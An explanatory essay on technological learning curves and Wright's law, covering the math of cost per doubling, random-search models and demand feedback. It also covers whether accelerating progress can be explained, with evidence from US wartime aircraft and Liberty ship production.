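# Learning curves in technology, and whether they explain accelerating progress

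## What a learning curve says

A learning curve relates a technology's unit cost to its cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. In many industries, unit cost falls by about the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This pattern accounts well for steady progress. But some technologies, including computing and artificial intelligence (AI), seem to improve at an increasing rate, and people disagree about whether learning curves can explain that too.

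Progress is exponential, or steady, when a technology improves by a constant percentage each year, so that its doubling time stays the same. A product whose cost halves every four years is one example, and Moore's law for computer chips, in its familiar form, is another. Progress is superexponential, or accelerating, when the yearly percentage rises and the doubling times shrink. For example, the first halving of cost might take four years, the next three, and the one after that two. A technology can become a million times cheaper without accelerating, so "exponential" here doesn't mean "very fast", as it often does in everyday speech.

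### The formula

The usual equation for a learning curve is a power law:

c = c₀ (x / x₀)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, c is the unit cost at that point, and c₀ is the cost at some earlier point x₀. The learning exponent b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The fraction by which the cost falls per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), is called the learning rate.

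At a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) equals 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If the thousandth unit costs $100, the two-thousandth costs $80 and the four-thousandth $64. After ten doublings, when cumulative production has risen about a thousandfold, the cost is $10.74, or about 11% of what it was. Each doubling lowers the unit cost by the same percentage but takes twice as many extra units as the one before. The first took 1,000 extra units and lowered the unit cost by $20, while the tenth took 512,000 and lowered it by less than $3.

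Taking logarithms of both sides turns the equation into a straight line with slope −b, which is why learning curves nearly always appear on charts with two logarithmic axes. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, recommended the straight line to managers because it is easier to draw and extend into the future. He described the aircraft industry's pattern as an 80% curve, meaning that cost falls to 80% of its previous level with each doubling. Engineers call that figure the progress ratio, and an 80% progress ratio is the same as a 20% learning rate.

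The exponent and the learning rate are different numbers that are easy to confuse. In Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, Max Roser compares the price of solar panels in 1976 ($106.09 per watt) with the price in 2019 (about $0.38). Installed capacity doubled 20.9 times in between. Each doubling divided the price by 1.31 on average, which is a learning rate of about 24%. Roser's footnote uses the 0.31 as if it were the exponent b and gets a learning rate of 19.3%. He also reports an average of 20.2% across many published studies.

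The word "cost" can also mislead, because some analysts apply the formula to the cost of the latest unit and others to the average cost of all units so far. In GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of a US government guide to cost estimates, the first ten units cost $100 each on average and the first twenty cost $90. The second ten must therefore have averaged $80 each, 20% less than the first ten, even though the overall average fell by only 10%.

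*Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000), which Clas-Otto Wene wrote for the International Energy Agency, reproduces 108 cases from manufacturing firms, with an average learning rate of 18%. The cases range from a fall of about 45% per doubling to a rise of 7 or 8%. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) puts most reported learning rates between 5% and 40%, but minerals and fossil fuels have shown almost no long-run decline. Roser says that most technologies do not follow the pattern, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples.

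It helps to separate the data from the equation. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, use one term for the plot of cost against cumulative production, whatever its shape, and reserve "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that the plot is a power law. The law is named after Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who published the relation for aircraft in 1936. They also warn that any such description is likely to fail when the product changes. The cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law well from 1909 until Ford stopped making it, but its successors performed better and cost more.

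### From the factory to the industry

Learning in the ordinary sense takes place inside a factory, as workers get quicker at repeated tasks and supervisors find out which steps cause trouble. *Learning by Doing* (Picker, 2012) summarises a study of one car assembly plant by the economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson. Each tenfold rise in cumulative production halved the average defect rate, a fall of about 19% per doubling. When the plant started a second shift, its defect rates began below those of the first, and absent workers made little difference to quality. Much of what workers had learned had evidently become part of the plant's equipment and procedures.

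A curve for a whole industry, which many writers call an experience curve, reflects many more causes of falling costs. Roser's list for solar panels includes larger factories, more research, cheaper raw materials, better methods of making silicon wafers, lower capital costs and stronger competition. Some of these have little to do with practice. Way and colleagues note that economies of scale depend on how much a firm makes now, whereas learning depends on how much it has made in total. A firm that opens a plant ten times the size of its old one may cut its costs at once, before anyone there has learned anything. But large plants usually arrive as total production climbs, so b includes their savings as well as those from learning.

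The exponent b for an industry thus combines the effects of everything that tended to happen as production grew. It can still be useful for forecasting if those things keep happening together. But it is risky to read b as a measure of how much people learn from making things, or to assume that extra production would have brought the same savings without the accompanying research and investment.

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) took the idea from factories into business strategy in the 1960s. Its founder, Bruce Henderson, later recalled in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that military contractors had long expected labour hours on repetitive work to fall by 10 to 15% per doubling. His firm found that the costs of parts for black-and-white and colour televisions improved at very different rates, even though the same workers made them in the same factory with the same processes. Labour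 alone could not explain the difference, but a learning curve could, since a product with a short history doubles its cumulative output sooner. Semiconductor prices then provided the main evidence. In one group of products, inflation-adjusted prices fell steadily by about 25% each time the industry's cumulative output doubled. In another, prices before adjustment for inflation stayed flat for long periods, after which inflation-adjusted prices began a long and fairly steep decline.

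By 1968 Henderson was writing for BCG that costs of every kind, including research, advertising and overhead, fall by 20 to 30% each time cumulative production doubles, but only if managers actively look for savings. This implied that firms should pursue market share. The firm with the largest share accumulates production fastest, so its costs should fall ahead of its rivals', which lets it cut prices and gain more share. In a 2013 retrospective, BCG still considered this kind of experience necessary but, in some industries, no longer enough, because firms that kept launching new products could overtake a rival that had only become better at making the old one.

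Energy forecasters used the curve differently, to help governments estimate how much support a clean but expensive technology would need before it could compete. The IEA book estimated that solar modules with a learning rate of 20% would match fossil fuels after about 200 gigawatts of cumulative production. With a learning rate of 22% the figure was 150 gigawatts, and with 18% it was 600, although the data then available fitted all three. Because the power law doesn't include time, forecasting the break-even date also requires an assumption about how quickly production will grow. The book put break-even around 2025 if production kept growing at 15% a year, and around 2015 if it grew twice as fast.

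Anyone fitting a learning curve must also decide whose production to count. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, examine this choice for electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. There are two main commercial types, with different materials and supply chains, and both Chinese and Western firms make them. If know-how passes freely among all these manufacturers, one curve is enough, and every new machine adds to a shared total. If know-how stays within each type and each group of firms, there are four curves, each based on a smaller total. Atouife and Jenkins find that such choices, all of them defensible, lead to widely different cost forecasts. They also note that the costs of nuclear reactors have risen over time globally, though South Korea's record suggests that local learning is possible.

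### Why the curve might be a power law

Henderson admitted that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism behind the curve, and added that the same was true of gravity. Muth (1986) offered an early explanation of the curve's shape in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, which treats improvement as a random search. In this model, people on the shop floor keep trying methods drawn at random from a fixed pool, and adopt a new one only if it costs less than the one in use.

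Suppose the costs in the pool are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, n draws cut that interval into n + 1 gaps of equal length. The cheapest method drawn lies at the end of the first gap, so its expected cost is 1/(n + 1). After 9 draws the expected cost is 0.1, and after 99 it is 0.01. For large n this is a power law with an exponent of 1, so doubling the number of draws halves the expected cost.

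This happens because each improvement makes the next one rarer. One draw in ten will beat a current cost of 0.1, but only one in a hundred will beat 0.01. Each improvement still removes half of the remaining cost on average, but the wait for the next one grows in proportion to the progress already made. Muth's theory also allows for slow starts, irregular gains and an eventual end to cost reduction, all of which appear in real factories.

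A halving per doubling is much steeper than the decline in most industries. A model can produce a slower decline by making cheap methods scarcer in the pool, or by accounting for how changing one part of a product disturbs others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) takes the second approach. In its model, a technology has n components, each of which affects d components, including itself. Each attempt at innovation picks one component at random and draws new costs for all the components it affects. Engineers keep the change only if the total cost of those components falls.

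With d equal to 1 this is Muth's case again. With d equal to 3, three random draws must add up to less than the present total, which is much harder. Once the cost has halved, the chance of a successful attempt is only an eighth of what it was, so each further halving takes about eight times as many attempts in total. Eight is three doublings, and a halving spread over three doublings comes to about 21% for each, close to the typical learning rate in manufacturing. In general the model gives

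b = 1 / (γd)

where γ (gamma) measures how scarce cheap versions of a single component are. The more tightly the parts of a design depend on one another, the smaller the exponent and the slower the progress. The number of parts makes no difference to the exponent in the long run.

In real designs, some parts affect almost nothing and others affect almost everything. A component can improve through its own redesign or through the redesign of another part that affects it, and how fast it improves depends on the easiest of these routes. The bottleneck is the component whose easiest route is harder than any other component's. The number of parts tied to that route replaces d, and McNerney and colleagues call this number the design complexity. If several components are equally bad bottlenecks, their improvements average out and the total cost declines smoothly. If there is only one, the cost stays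 flat for long stretches and occasionally drops sharply, so a sudden fall in price can occur with no change in the long-run rate of decline.

These models count attempts at improvement, while a learning curve counts units produced. The two agree only if attempts rise in step with production, and McNerney and colleagues acknowledge a serious debate over whether cumulative production, investment, research spending or time is the best stand-in for attempts. A good fit to a power law also doesn't confirm that random search is at work. In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) derives the same shape from a learner who masters situations as they come up, where a few situations are common and a great many are rare. The learner soon masters the common ones but keeps meeting unfamiliar rare ones for a very long time. He concludes that we cannot infer how a learning system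 works inside from the shape of its curve.

The exponent is fixed in both search models. In Muth's model it depends on the pool of possible methods, and in McNerney and colleagues' it also depends on the design. Neither the pool nor the design changes as production accumulates, so the long-run gain per doubling of attempts stays the same, and yearly progress can accelerate only if attempts multiply faster. The exponent could rise if engineers reorganised a product so that its parts depended less on one another, or if they searched using knowledge of what had worked before instead of at random. McNerney and colleagues raise both possibilities but do not model them.

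## When a learning curve gives steady progress and when it gives accelerating progress

Because Wright's law leaves out time, the growth of production largely decides whether progress along a learning curve is steady, slowing or accelerating.

### Steady growth in production

Suppose cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, so that after t years x = x₀e^(gt). Wright's law then becomes

c = c₀ (e^(gt))^(−b) = c₀ e^(−bgt)

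Cost falls at the constant rate b times g, which is Moore's law in its general form. Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors* traces this result to the political scientist Devendra Sahal, who pointed it out in 1979. If cumulative production grows by 40% a year and the learning rate is 20%, each year multiplies the cost by 1.4^(−0.32), or about 0.90, so the cost falls by about 10% a year. (In the formula g is a continuous rate, and 40% a year corresponds to a g of about 0.34.)

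Solar panels fit the result closely. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that cumulative production of solar modules grew at a continuous rate of 0.318 a year over 41 years, with a learning exponent of 0.380. Multiplying the two gives 0.121, the rate at which the price actually fell. The same data show that a steeper learning curve doesn't guarantee faster progress. Sodium and carbon black, two industrial chemicals, both became about 1.3% cheaper each year. Sodium's exponent was more than four times as large, but its cumulative production grew by only about 1.2% a year, against 4.6% for carbon black.

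Steady growth in production seems to be common. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 technologies they studied. Under those conditions, Wright's law and Moore's law fit past data about equally well. Their predictions differ when the growth rate of production changes.

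If annual production stops growing, costs fall more and more slowly even if the learning rate stays the same, because each doubling of cumulative production takes longer. A factory that makes the same number of units every year doubles its cumulative production in the second year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. At a learning rate of 20%, its cost per unit falls by 20% in the second year, 3% in the eleventh and 1.6% in the twenty-first.

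Progress accelerates only if b times g rises. This can happen because production growth speeds up for reasons outside the industry, because lower costs attract enough extra demand to speed it up, or because the learning exponent rises.

### Production speeds up for outside reasons

A war, a subsidy or a new use in another industry can make production grow faster, and costs then fall faster even though the learning curve stays the same. For example, if a product has a 20% learning rate and the growth of its cumulative production rises from 20% to 80% a year, it goes from getting about 6% cheaper each year to about 17% cheaper.

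The shift takes time, because cumulative production includes all the units made before the boom. Suppose yearly output has long grown by 20% a year and then starts growing by 80%. Cumulative production grows by 30% in the first year of the boom, 42% in the second and 53% in the third. The yearly fall in cost goes from about 6% to 8%, then 11%, then 13%, and gets close to 17% only after several more years. So a single jump in the growth rate of output produces a period of accelerating progress, followed by steady progress at a higher rate. Someone who looked at the data in the third year could easily mistake the transition for a lasting acceleration.

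Sustained acceleration requires very rapid growth in production. At a 20% learning rate, halving the cost takes about 3.1 doublings of cumulative production, or an 8.6-fold increase. If three successive halvings take four, three and two years, cumulative production has to grow by 71% a year during the first, 105% during the second and 193% during the third. After nine years, it is about 640 times its starting level.

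Where production accelerated, the learning curve explains why the fall in cost accelerated too, but it doesn't explain why production accelerated. Sometimes the reason is plain, as when a government orders thousands of aircraft for a war. In other cases people bought more because the product was getting cheaper. Falling cost is then both a cause and an effect of rising production, and that feedback needs its own analysis.

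### Lower costs bring in more demand

Kleidon, Lesch and Conser (2025), in *Electricity in international comparison*, describe this feedback loop for wind and solar power. A new technology starts out expensive, so few people buy it. If something such as a subsidy lowers the cost, demand rises and producers make more, which may lower the cost again. The strength of the feedback is how strongly demand responds to cost multiplied by how strongly cost responds to production, so the loop doesn't work if either response is missing. In France, the cost of nuclear power rose as the country built more reactors, so extra orders could not start a cycle of falling costs.

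Economists and marketing researchers have studied such loops for decades. In a 1980 paper on consumer durables, Frank Bass combined falling costs from experience with a constant demand elasticity. Russell's *Comments on "The Relationship between Diffusion Rates, Experience Curves, and Demand Elasticities"* (1980) discusses that paper.

A simple version takes only a few steps. Demand elasticity, e, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Assume that e is constant and that competition keeps the price equal to the cost. The quantity bought each year is then proportional to c^(−e). By Wright's law c is proportional to x^(−b), so yearly purchases are proportional to x^(be). Yearly purchases are also the rate at which cumulative production grows, which gives

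dx/dt = K x^(be)

where K is a constant that reflects the size of the market. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate of cumulative production, K x^(be − 1). Everything now depends on whether b times e is below, at or above 1.

When be is below 1, the growth rate falls as production accumulates, so cumulative production grows more slowly than an exponential. If be is one half, cumulative production eventually grows in proportion to the square of time, and the yearly fall in cost shrinks towards zero. Yearly output would not grow at all without the feedback, but the feedback alone cannot keep progress steady.

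When be is exactly 1, the growth rate is the constant K. Production grows exponentially and so, by Sahal's result, progress is steady.

When be is above 1, the growth rate rises with every unit made, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If be is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. A first doubling of four years is followed by one of two years, then one year, then six months. However many terms we add, the sum never exceeds eight years, so the curve reaches infinity in the eighth year. This is a finite-time singularity. In general it arrives after

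1 / ((be − 1) g₀)

years, where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove a more general version. Any quantity that grows at least as fast as a constant times its own p-th power, with p above 1, reaches infinity no later than the date this kind of formula gives. If p is 1 or less and the constant stays bounded, it never does. No factory can make infinitely many units, of course, so the singularity marks a date by which the assumptions must have failed.

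The elasticity needed to cross the threshold is 1/b, and it depends strongly on the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Learning exponent b | Demand elasticity at which be = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 1.4 |

At a typical learning rate of 20%, demand elasticity must exceed about 3.1 for progress to accelerate. Each time the price halves, people must buy more than 8.6 times as many units, so total spending must more than quadruple. This is possible for a cheap new product with many untried uses, but hard to sustain once the product takes up a noticeable share of buyers' budgets.

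Dividing the growth rate of production by the rate at which the price fell is an unreliable way to measure the elasticity, because it counts all the growth in demand as a response to the lower price, including any that came from subsidies or rising incomes. Whenever production and cost both follow steady exponentials, Sahal's result makes this ratio equal to 1/b, so the method puts every steadily improving technology right at the threshold. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues' figures give 0.318 divided by 0.121, or 2.6, which is also the value of 1/b.

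Magee and Devezas (2016), in *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory*, at least keep price and income apart in their equations, though they assume for simplicity that demand responds equally strongly to both. They asked whether better technology reduces the total use of materials, or whether people buy so much more that total use rises. None of their 57 cases combined elasticity and technical progress in a way that would reduce total use. Demand clearly responds to better and cheaper products, but the elasticity could be far below 3.1 and still produce this result. In their model, if a technology improves by 20% a year while population grows by 1% and income per person by 2%, an elasticity of 0.9 is enough to keep the use of materials from falling.

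### Feedback combined with outside growth

Most markets also grow for reasons unrelated to the product's price, such as rising population and income. If these would raise demand at a rate a even at a constant price, the equation becomes

dx/dt = K e^(at) x^(be)

(The e in e^(at) is the mathematical constant, and the e in be is still the elasticity.) The growth rate of cumulative production is now K e^(at) x^(be − 1). With be below 1, two forces act on it. Outside growth pushes it up at rate a, while accumulated production pulls it down at (1 − be) times the current growth rate. If growth is slow, the push wins and growth speeds up, and if growth is fast, the pull wins and it slows down. It therefore settles where the two are equal, at

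g = a / (1 − be)

The cost then falls at the steady rate ba/(1 − be). With a learning rate of 20%, an elasticity of 1.5 and outside growth of 10% a year, cumulative production eventually grows at about 19% a year, nearly twice as fast as without the feedback. With an elasticity of 2.5, it grows at about 51% a year. Feedback below the threshold can thus make progress much faster, and progress can accelerate for years before it settles at a steady long-run rate. At the threshold, where be equals 1, outside growth makes the growth rate rise for ever, though it stays finite at every date.

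The same formula appears in the theory of economic growth. In Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model of learning by doing, productivity is proportional to cumulative investment raised to a power λ (lambda). Groth (2016), in *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing*, shows that if λ is below 1 and the labour force grows at rate n, the economy settles at a growth rate of n/(1 − λ). Here λ corresponds to be, and n to a. At λ = 1, growth can continue even if the labour force doesn't grow. From a rough estimate using shipbuilding and aircraft data, with an allowance for what industries learn from each other, Groth concluded that a λ above about two thirds is fairly implausible.

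Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, argued that the case of exactly 1 is implausible. Several theories of the time produced permanent growth by assuming that output was proportional to capital, broadly defined, which means an exponent of 1 on capital. Solow raised the exponent to 1.05, a change he thought might be too small to detect in data. With a tenth of output invested each year and a capital stock worth about one year's output, output became infinite in about 200 years. With an exponent slightly below 1, permanent growth disappeared.

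His argument applies to learning curves too. If demand feedback alone had produced the steady growth that Nagy and colleagues found in many industries, b times e would have to be almost exactly 1 in each industry, even though their learning rates and customers have little in common. Outside growth combined with weaker feedback gives steady progress without that coincidence, so it is the more likely explanation.

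A constant elasticity is also unrealistic over long periods, because markets fill up. Kleidon and colleagues describe the spread of wind and solar power with a logistic equation, in which the growth rate is r(1 − N/K). Here N is the electricity that wind and solar supply, and K is total electricity consumption. If r is 30% a year, growth is 27% when they supply a tenth of the electricity, 15% when they supply half and 3% when they supply nine tenths. An industry might therefore be above the threshold when its product is new and fall below it later. Progress would accelerate for a while, and a curve fitted to that period would wrongly predict a singularity.

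### The learning curve gets steeper

So far b has been constant. If b rises, progress can accelerate even while production grows at a constant rate. For example, if cumulative production grows by 40% a year, cost falls by about 10% a year at a learning rate of 20%, and by about 16% a year once the learning rate reaches 30%.

One possible cause is a new method of production. Solow's book *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'* combines a smooth fall in labour per unit as firms invest with separate innovations that arrive at random and make labour per unit drop at once. A single innovation lowers the cost but need not change b. If b stays the same, the line on a learning-curve chart shifts down and continues at its old slope. If such drops keep arriving at about the same rate per doubling, a line fitted through all of them is steeper than it would be without them, but progress is still steady.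 Progress accelerates only if the drops become larger or more frequent.

A new product can also accelerate progress temporarily by starting a new learning curve. Groth notes that learning on a single production line tends to taper off, while a new product begins with much left to learn. Its cumulative output also doubles quickly at first, so costs may fall fast for some years and then more slowly. Sustained acceleration would need a succession of new products, each improving faster than the last.

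The exponent could also rise because the product helps to improve itself. For instance, engineers use computers to design better computers, and as these tools improve, each further doubling might bring more progress. AI systems that do AI research would be a much stronger case. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this case as a question about the returns from reinvesting intelligence in itself. Robots that build robots would create a similar loop in manufacturing.

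### Three checks for every case

Whether a learning curve explains a particular acceleration depends on three checks.

A chart of cost against year, with a logarithmic axis for cost, shows whether progress accelerated in calendar time. Steady progress appears as a straight line, and accelerating progress as a line that bends downwards. A large total fall in cost does not establish acceleration. Neither do two or three years of fast decline, since prices also move with material costs and profit margins.

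A learning curve fully explains an accelerating fall in cost only if cumulative production accelerated enough to account for it. The exponent used to test this should come from the period before the acceleration, because an exponent fitted to the whole record would already reflect part of the acceleration. Suppose the yearly fall in cost rose from 6% to 17%, and the earlier learning rate was 20%. For the learning curve to explain the change, growth in cumulative production must have risen from about 20% to about 80% a year. If it rose only to 40%, the learning curve accounts for a fall of 10% a year, and the rest needs another explanation.

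Plotting cost against cumulative production, with both axes logarithmic, helps test whether a learning curve explains accelerating progress. If progress accelerated over time and the line stayed straight, faster growth in production can account for the acceleration. Production may have grown faster because falling costs raised demand or because of outside causes, and telling these apart takes evidence about why people bought more. If the line bends downwards, either the learning exponent b, which sets the line's steepness, has risen or something other than production has lowered the cost.

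A learning curve can also bend because the records leave out early production. Suppose an industry made 1,000 units before anyone kept records, and its true learning rate is 20% throughout. When the recorded total goes from 100 to 200, the true total only goes from 1,100 to 1,200, and the cost falls by less than 3%. When the recorded total goes from 10,000 to 20,000, the cost falls by about 19%. The industry seems to learn faster and faster on the chart, though its learning rate never changed. Lafond and colleagues correct for this by assuming that production before the records began grew at the average rate in the data. If the first recorded year has an output of 100 units and growth is 20% a year, they add 500 earlier units. The correction is large for products whose production grows slowly, and raises their estimated exponents.

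Even a straight line doesn't show that production caused the fall in cost. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, a study of 28 areas of technology, found that performance followed time more closely than it followed the number of patents, a measure of effort. It concluded that where designs change, Wright's law is a "shadow" of Moore's law. On this view, technologies improve exponentially anyway, and a learning curve appears because effort happens to grow exponentially too. This explanation is very hard to rule out while production grows steadily. A surge in production gives a better test, because if progress depends only on time, cost should keep falling at the same yearly rate.

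## Aircraft and wartime factories: does production cause the fall in cost?

American aircraft production surged during the Second World War, a few years after Theodore Wright described the learning curve in that industry.

### What Wright measured

Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation. For his 1936 paper, *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*, he plotted the cost of a given aircraft model in a given factory against the number built. Labour cost fell most steeply, by about 20% with each doubling of that number. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a US Air Force study from the 1960s, says that his hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far, not the labour cost of the latest one. After the first few aircraft, the learning rate is nearly the same for both measures. If the average follows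 a power law with an exponent of 0.32, the labour cost of the latest aircraft soon settles at about 68% of the average, after which both fall by 20% per doubling.

Wright attributed the fall in cost to more than practice. According to a LessWrong post, *Learning by doing: Moore's law, Wright's law, Arrow's law* (2026), he thought workers got better at their jobs, and he mentioned time-and-motion studies, in which managers observe a task closely to find a quicker way of doing it. He also pointed to better tools, which saved time and let the factory hire less skilled workers. Lower wages reduce the labour cost of an aircraft even if it takes as many hours to build. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve.

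### How costs can fall without learning

The simplest objection to the claim that production lowers costs is that lower costs can also raise production, because cheaper goods sell better. Suppose a new alloy makes an engine cheaper. Customers buy more engines, and cumulative production rises faster. Low costs then coincide with high production, even though making the extra engines did nothing to reduce costs.

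Whether production causes the fall in cost matters to a government that wants to buy solar panels to make them cheaper, and to anyone who wants to explain an acceleration in progress by an acceleration in production. It matters little for forecasts while production keeps growing as before.

The economist William Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), analysed the problem with two equations:

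p = h + bg

g = z + ep

Here p is the yearly rate at which the price falls, and g is the growth rate of output. The rate p is the sum of an outside rate h and the true learning exponent b times g. Nordhaus uses "outside" for every source of lower costs except the learning curve, including research, economies of scale, new inventions and knowledge from other industries. The rate g is the sum of z, the growth in output due to rising population and income, and the demand elasticity e times p. All these rates are constant, so cumulative output also grows at the rate g.

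Each equation contains the other's result, and solving them together gives

p = (h + bz) / (1 − be)

g = (z + eh) / (1 − be)

as long as be is below 1. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative output sees only p and g, and takes the ratio p/g as the learning exponent. Dividing the first of Nordhaus's equations by g shows what that ratio contains:

p/g = b + h/g

The apparent exponent is therefore too high by h/g, the outside rate of progress divided by the growth rate of output.

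Suppose an industry has no learning, so b is 0, while h and z are both 5% a year and the elasticity is 1. The price then falls by 5% a year. Output grows by 10% a year, half from rising population and income and half from the falling price. The apparent exponent is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5, which corresponds to an apparent learning rate of about 29%, higher than the rate for Wright's aircraft factory.

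The error here comes from outside progress taking place while output grows steadily, not from the extra sales. If buyers ignored the price, output would grow by only 5% a year and the apparent exponent would be 1, a learning rate of 50%. In real data, which fluctuate, buyers' response to price also causes an error. Thompson tested this with simulated data in which cost depended only on time and on random disturbances that lasted for a while. When demand responded to price, the usual calculation still showed an effect of experience.

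More years of steady data would not help, because very different causes can produce identical records. In every row of the table below, z is 5% and the elasticity is 1, so output grows by 10% a year and the price falls by 5%. The last column shows what would happen if a government bought enough to raise output growth to 20%.

| True exponent b | Outside progress h | Yearly fall in price, output growing 10% | Yearly fall in price, output growing 20% |
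|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 10% |

Nordhaus concluded that published learning exponents are generally too high. He warned that energy models built on them will tend to select technologies that only appear to have high learning rates. In his own tests on economy-wide and industry data, the exponents varied greatly when he changed the equation. Adding a time trend, the usual way to allow for outside progress, could change an industry's exponent more than tenfold. When output grows steadily, the logarithm of cumulative output is almost a straight line in time, so it is nearly impossible to separate the effect of production from that of outside progress.

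### The wartime experiment

To separate the two causes, researchers need orders that don't depend on price and production that grows unevenly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found both conditions in US military production between 1940 and 1945.

US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. The military situation, not the price of weapons, determined the total. In 1940, price was one of twelve criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942 the War Production Board listed only three, in order of importance: speed of delivery, keeping the best facilities for the items that were hardest to make, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

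Price may still have had some influence on orders. If two aircraft could do the same job, the military may have preferred the cheaper one, and a factory that learned quickly could hope for repeat orders. Lafond and colleagues consider these effects small, because most manufacturers were already working near full capacity and the government had little freedom to choose the most efficient ones.

Production also rose and fell as it rarely does in peacetime. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut output sharply by the following spring. The labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. This is evidence against economies of scale as the main cause, because costs should have risen when monthly output fell if they were. It doesn't separate the effect of experience from that of time, because experience kept accumulating as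 time passed.

To separate the effect of experience from the outside trend, Lafond and colleagues compared periods in which cumulative production grew at different rates. Suppose it grows by 40% in one month, when cost falls by 10%, and by 5% in another, when cost falls by 3%. The extra 35 percentage points of growth go with an extra 7 points of cost reduction, so b is 7/35, or 0.2. Experience then accounts for 8 points of the fall in the first month and 1 point in the second. The remaining 2 points in each month are the outside trend.

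They applied this method to three sets of data. The first has 152 monthly records of labour hours per unit, of which 124 come from aircraft production, 5 from ships and 23 from Ford's archives. The second has the total unit costs of 523 military products, each at an early and a late date. Some of these costs come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. In this set, they mainly compared products whose output multiplied many times with those whose output grew less. The third has price indices for War Department contracts.

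| Data | Learning rate if time is ignored | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall in cost due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 records | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 indices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

In the labour data, cumulative production grew by about 20% a month on average. With an exponent of 0.217, that growth accounts for 4.4 percentage points of the 6.6% monthly fall in labour hours, and the outside trend accounts for the other 2.2. Experience explains about two thirds of that fall, but only 40% of the fall in unit costs and 46% of the fall in contract prices. Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the version in the *Journal of Economic History*, reaches the same conclusion.

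Cumulative experience drove about half of the decline in prices, although Our World in Data cites this work as showing that experience drove prices down. The rest of the decline would have happened without any extra experience.

The estimates are less certain than the split suggests. For the labour data, a calculation based on the level of labour hours instead of their monthly change gives a trend of only about 0.5% a month, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Lafond and colleagues prefer monthly changes because errors in the levels persist from one month to the next. The contract prices are the weakest evidence. Lafond and colleagues left out the Quartermaster service, which bought common goods such as clothing, because its prices rose. When they allowed each remaining service its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience vanished, though the margin of error was wide enough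 to include their main estimate.

They also had to guess how much experience firms had before the war. American factories had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and about 300,000 during it, so the researchers assumed that prior experience with each model equaled 20% of its wartime output. For the P-61 Black Widow, a fighter of which 680 were built, that meant experience equivalent to 136 aircraft. Other assumptions often attributed more of the fall in cost to the time trend, but only implausible ones raised its share above about 70%.

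Wartime contracts may have weakened learning. The government renegotiated most large contracts after the work was done and typically allowed a profit of 5 to 13%, so a firm that cut its costs kept little of the saving. A competitive market might reward learning more. But many wartime factories made one fixed design in huge numbers. Boeing built 6,981 B-17 bombers and froze the main design after the first 134. Learning curves for computers or solar panels cover many successive designs, so the wartime results may not apply to them.

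### Liberty ships and what counts as experience

These estimates of "experience" include more than practice, as any industry's learning exponent does, and the wartime Liberty ships are a well-known case that shows how much more. American yards built these standard cargo ships in large numbers, and the labour hours per ship fell steeply. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall to learning by the workers and the yards.

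Thompson collected better data on the yards' equipment for a study published in 2001. He found that Rapping and others had greatly overestimated learning, and that labour productivity had improved mostly because of investment. A yard that installs more cranes and welding machines needs fewer labour hours per ship, but it also has to pay for the machines. Labour hours therefore exaggerate the fall in total cost. Some yards also saved time by building worse ships, and a learning curve that counts every ship as equal treats that saving as progress.

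The same caution applies to the wartime labour data, in which labour hours fell more than seven times as fast as the products' unit costs. Lafond and colleagues suggest that investment and the large number of aircraft in the labour data may explain part of the gap, since the aircraft industry was improving unusually fast.

Whether investment should count as an effect of production depends on the question. Yards bought equipment because they had enormous orders, so the orders reduced labour hours through machines as well as through practice. Both effects matter when deciding whether large orders will make a product cheaper, provided that the cost of the machines is included, but only practice matters when asking whether people learn by repetition. Research raises the same difficulty. In a study of the chemical industry that Lafond and colleagues describe, cost followed production experience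 most closely for products that had their own research projects. The study argued that production raises the returns to such research.

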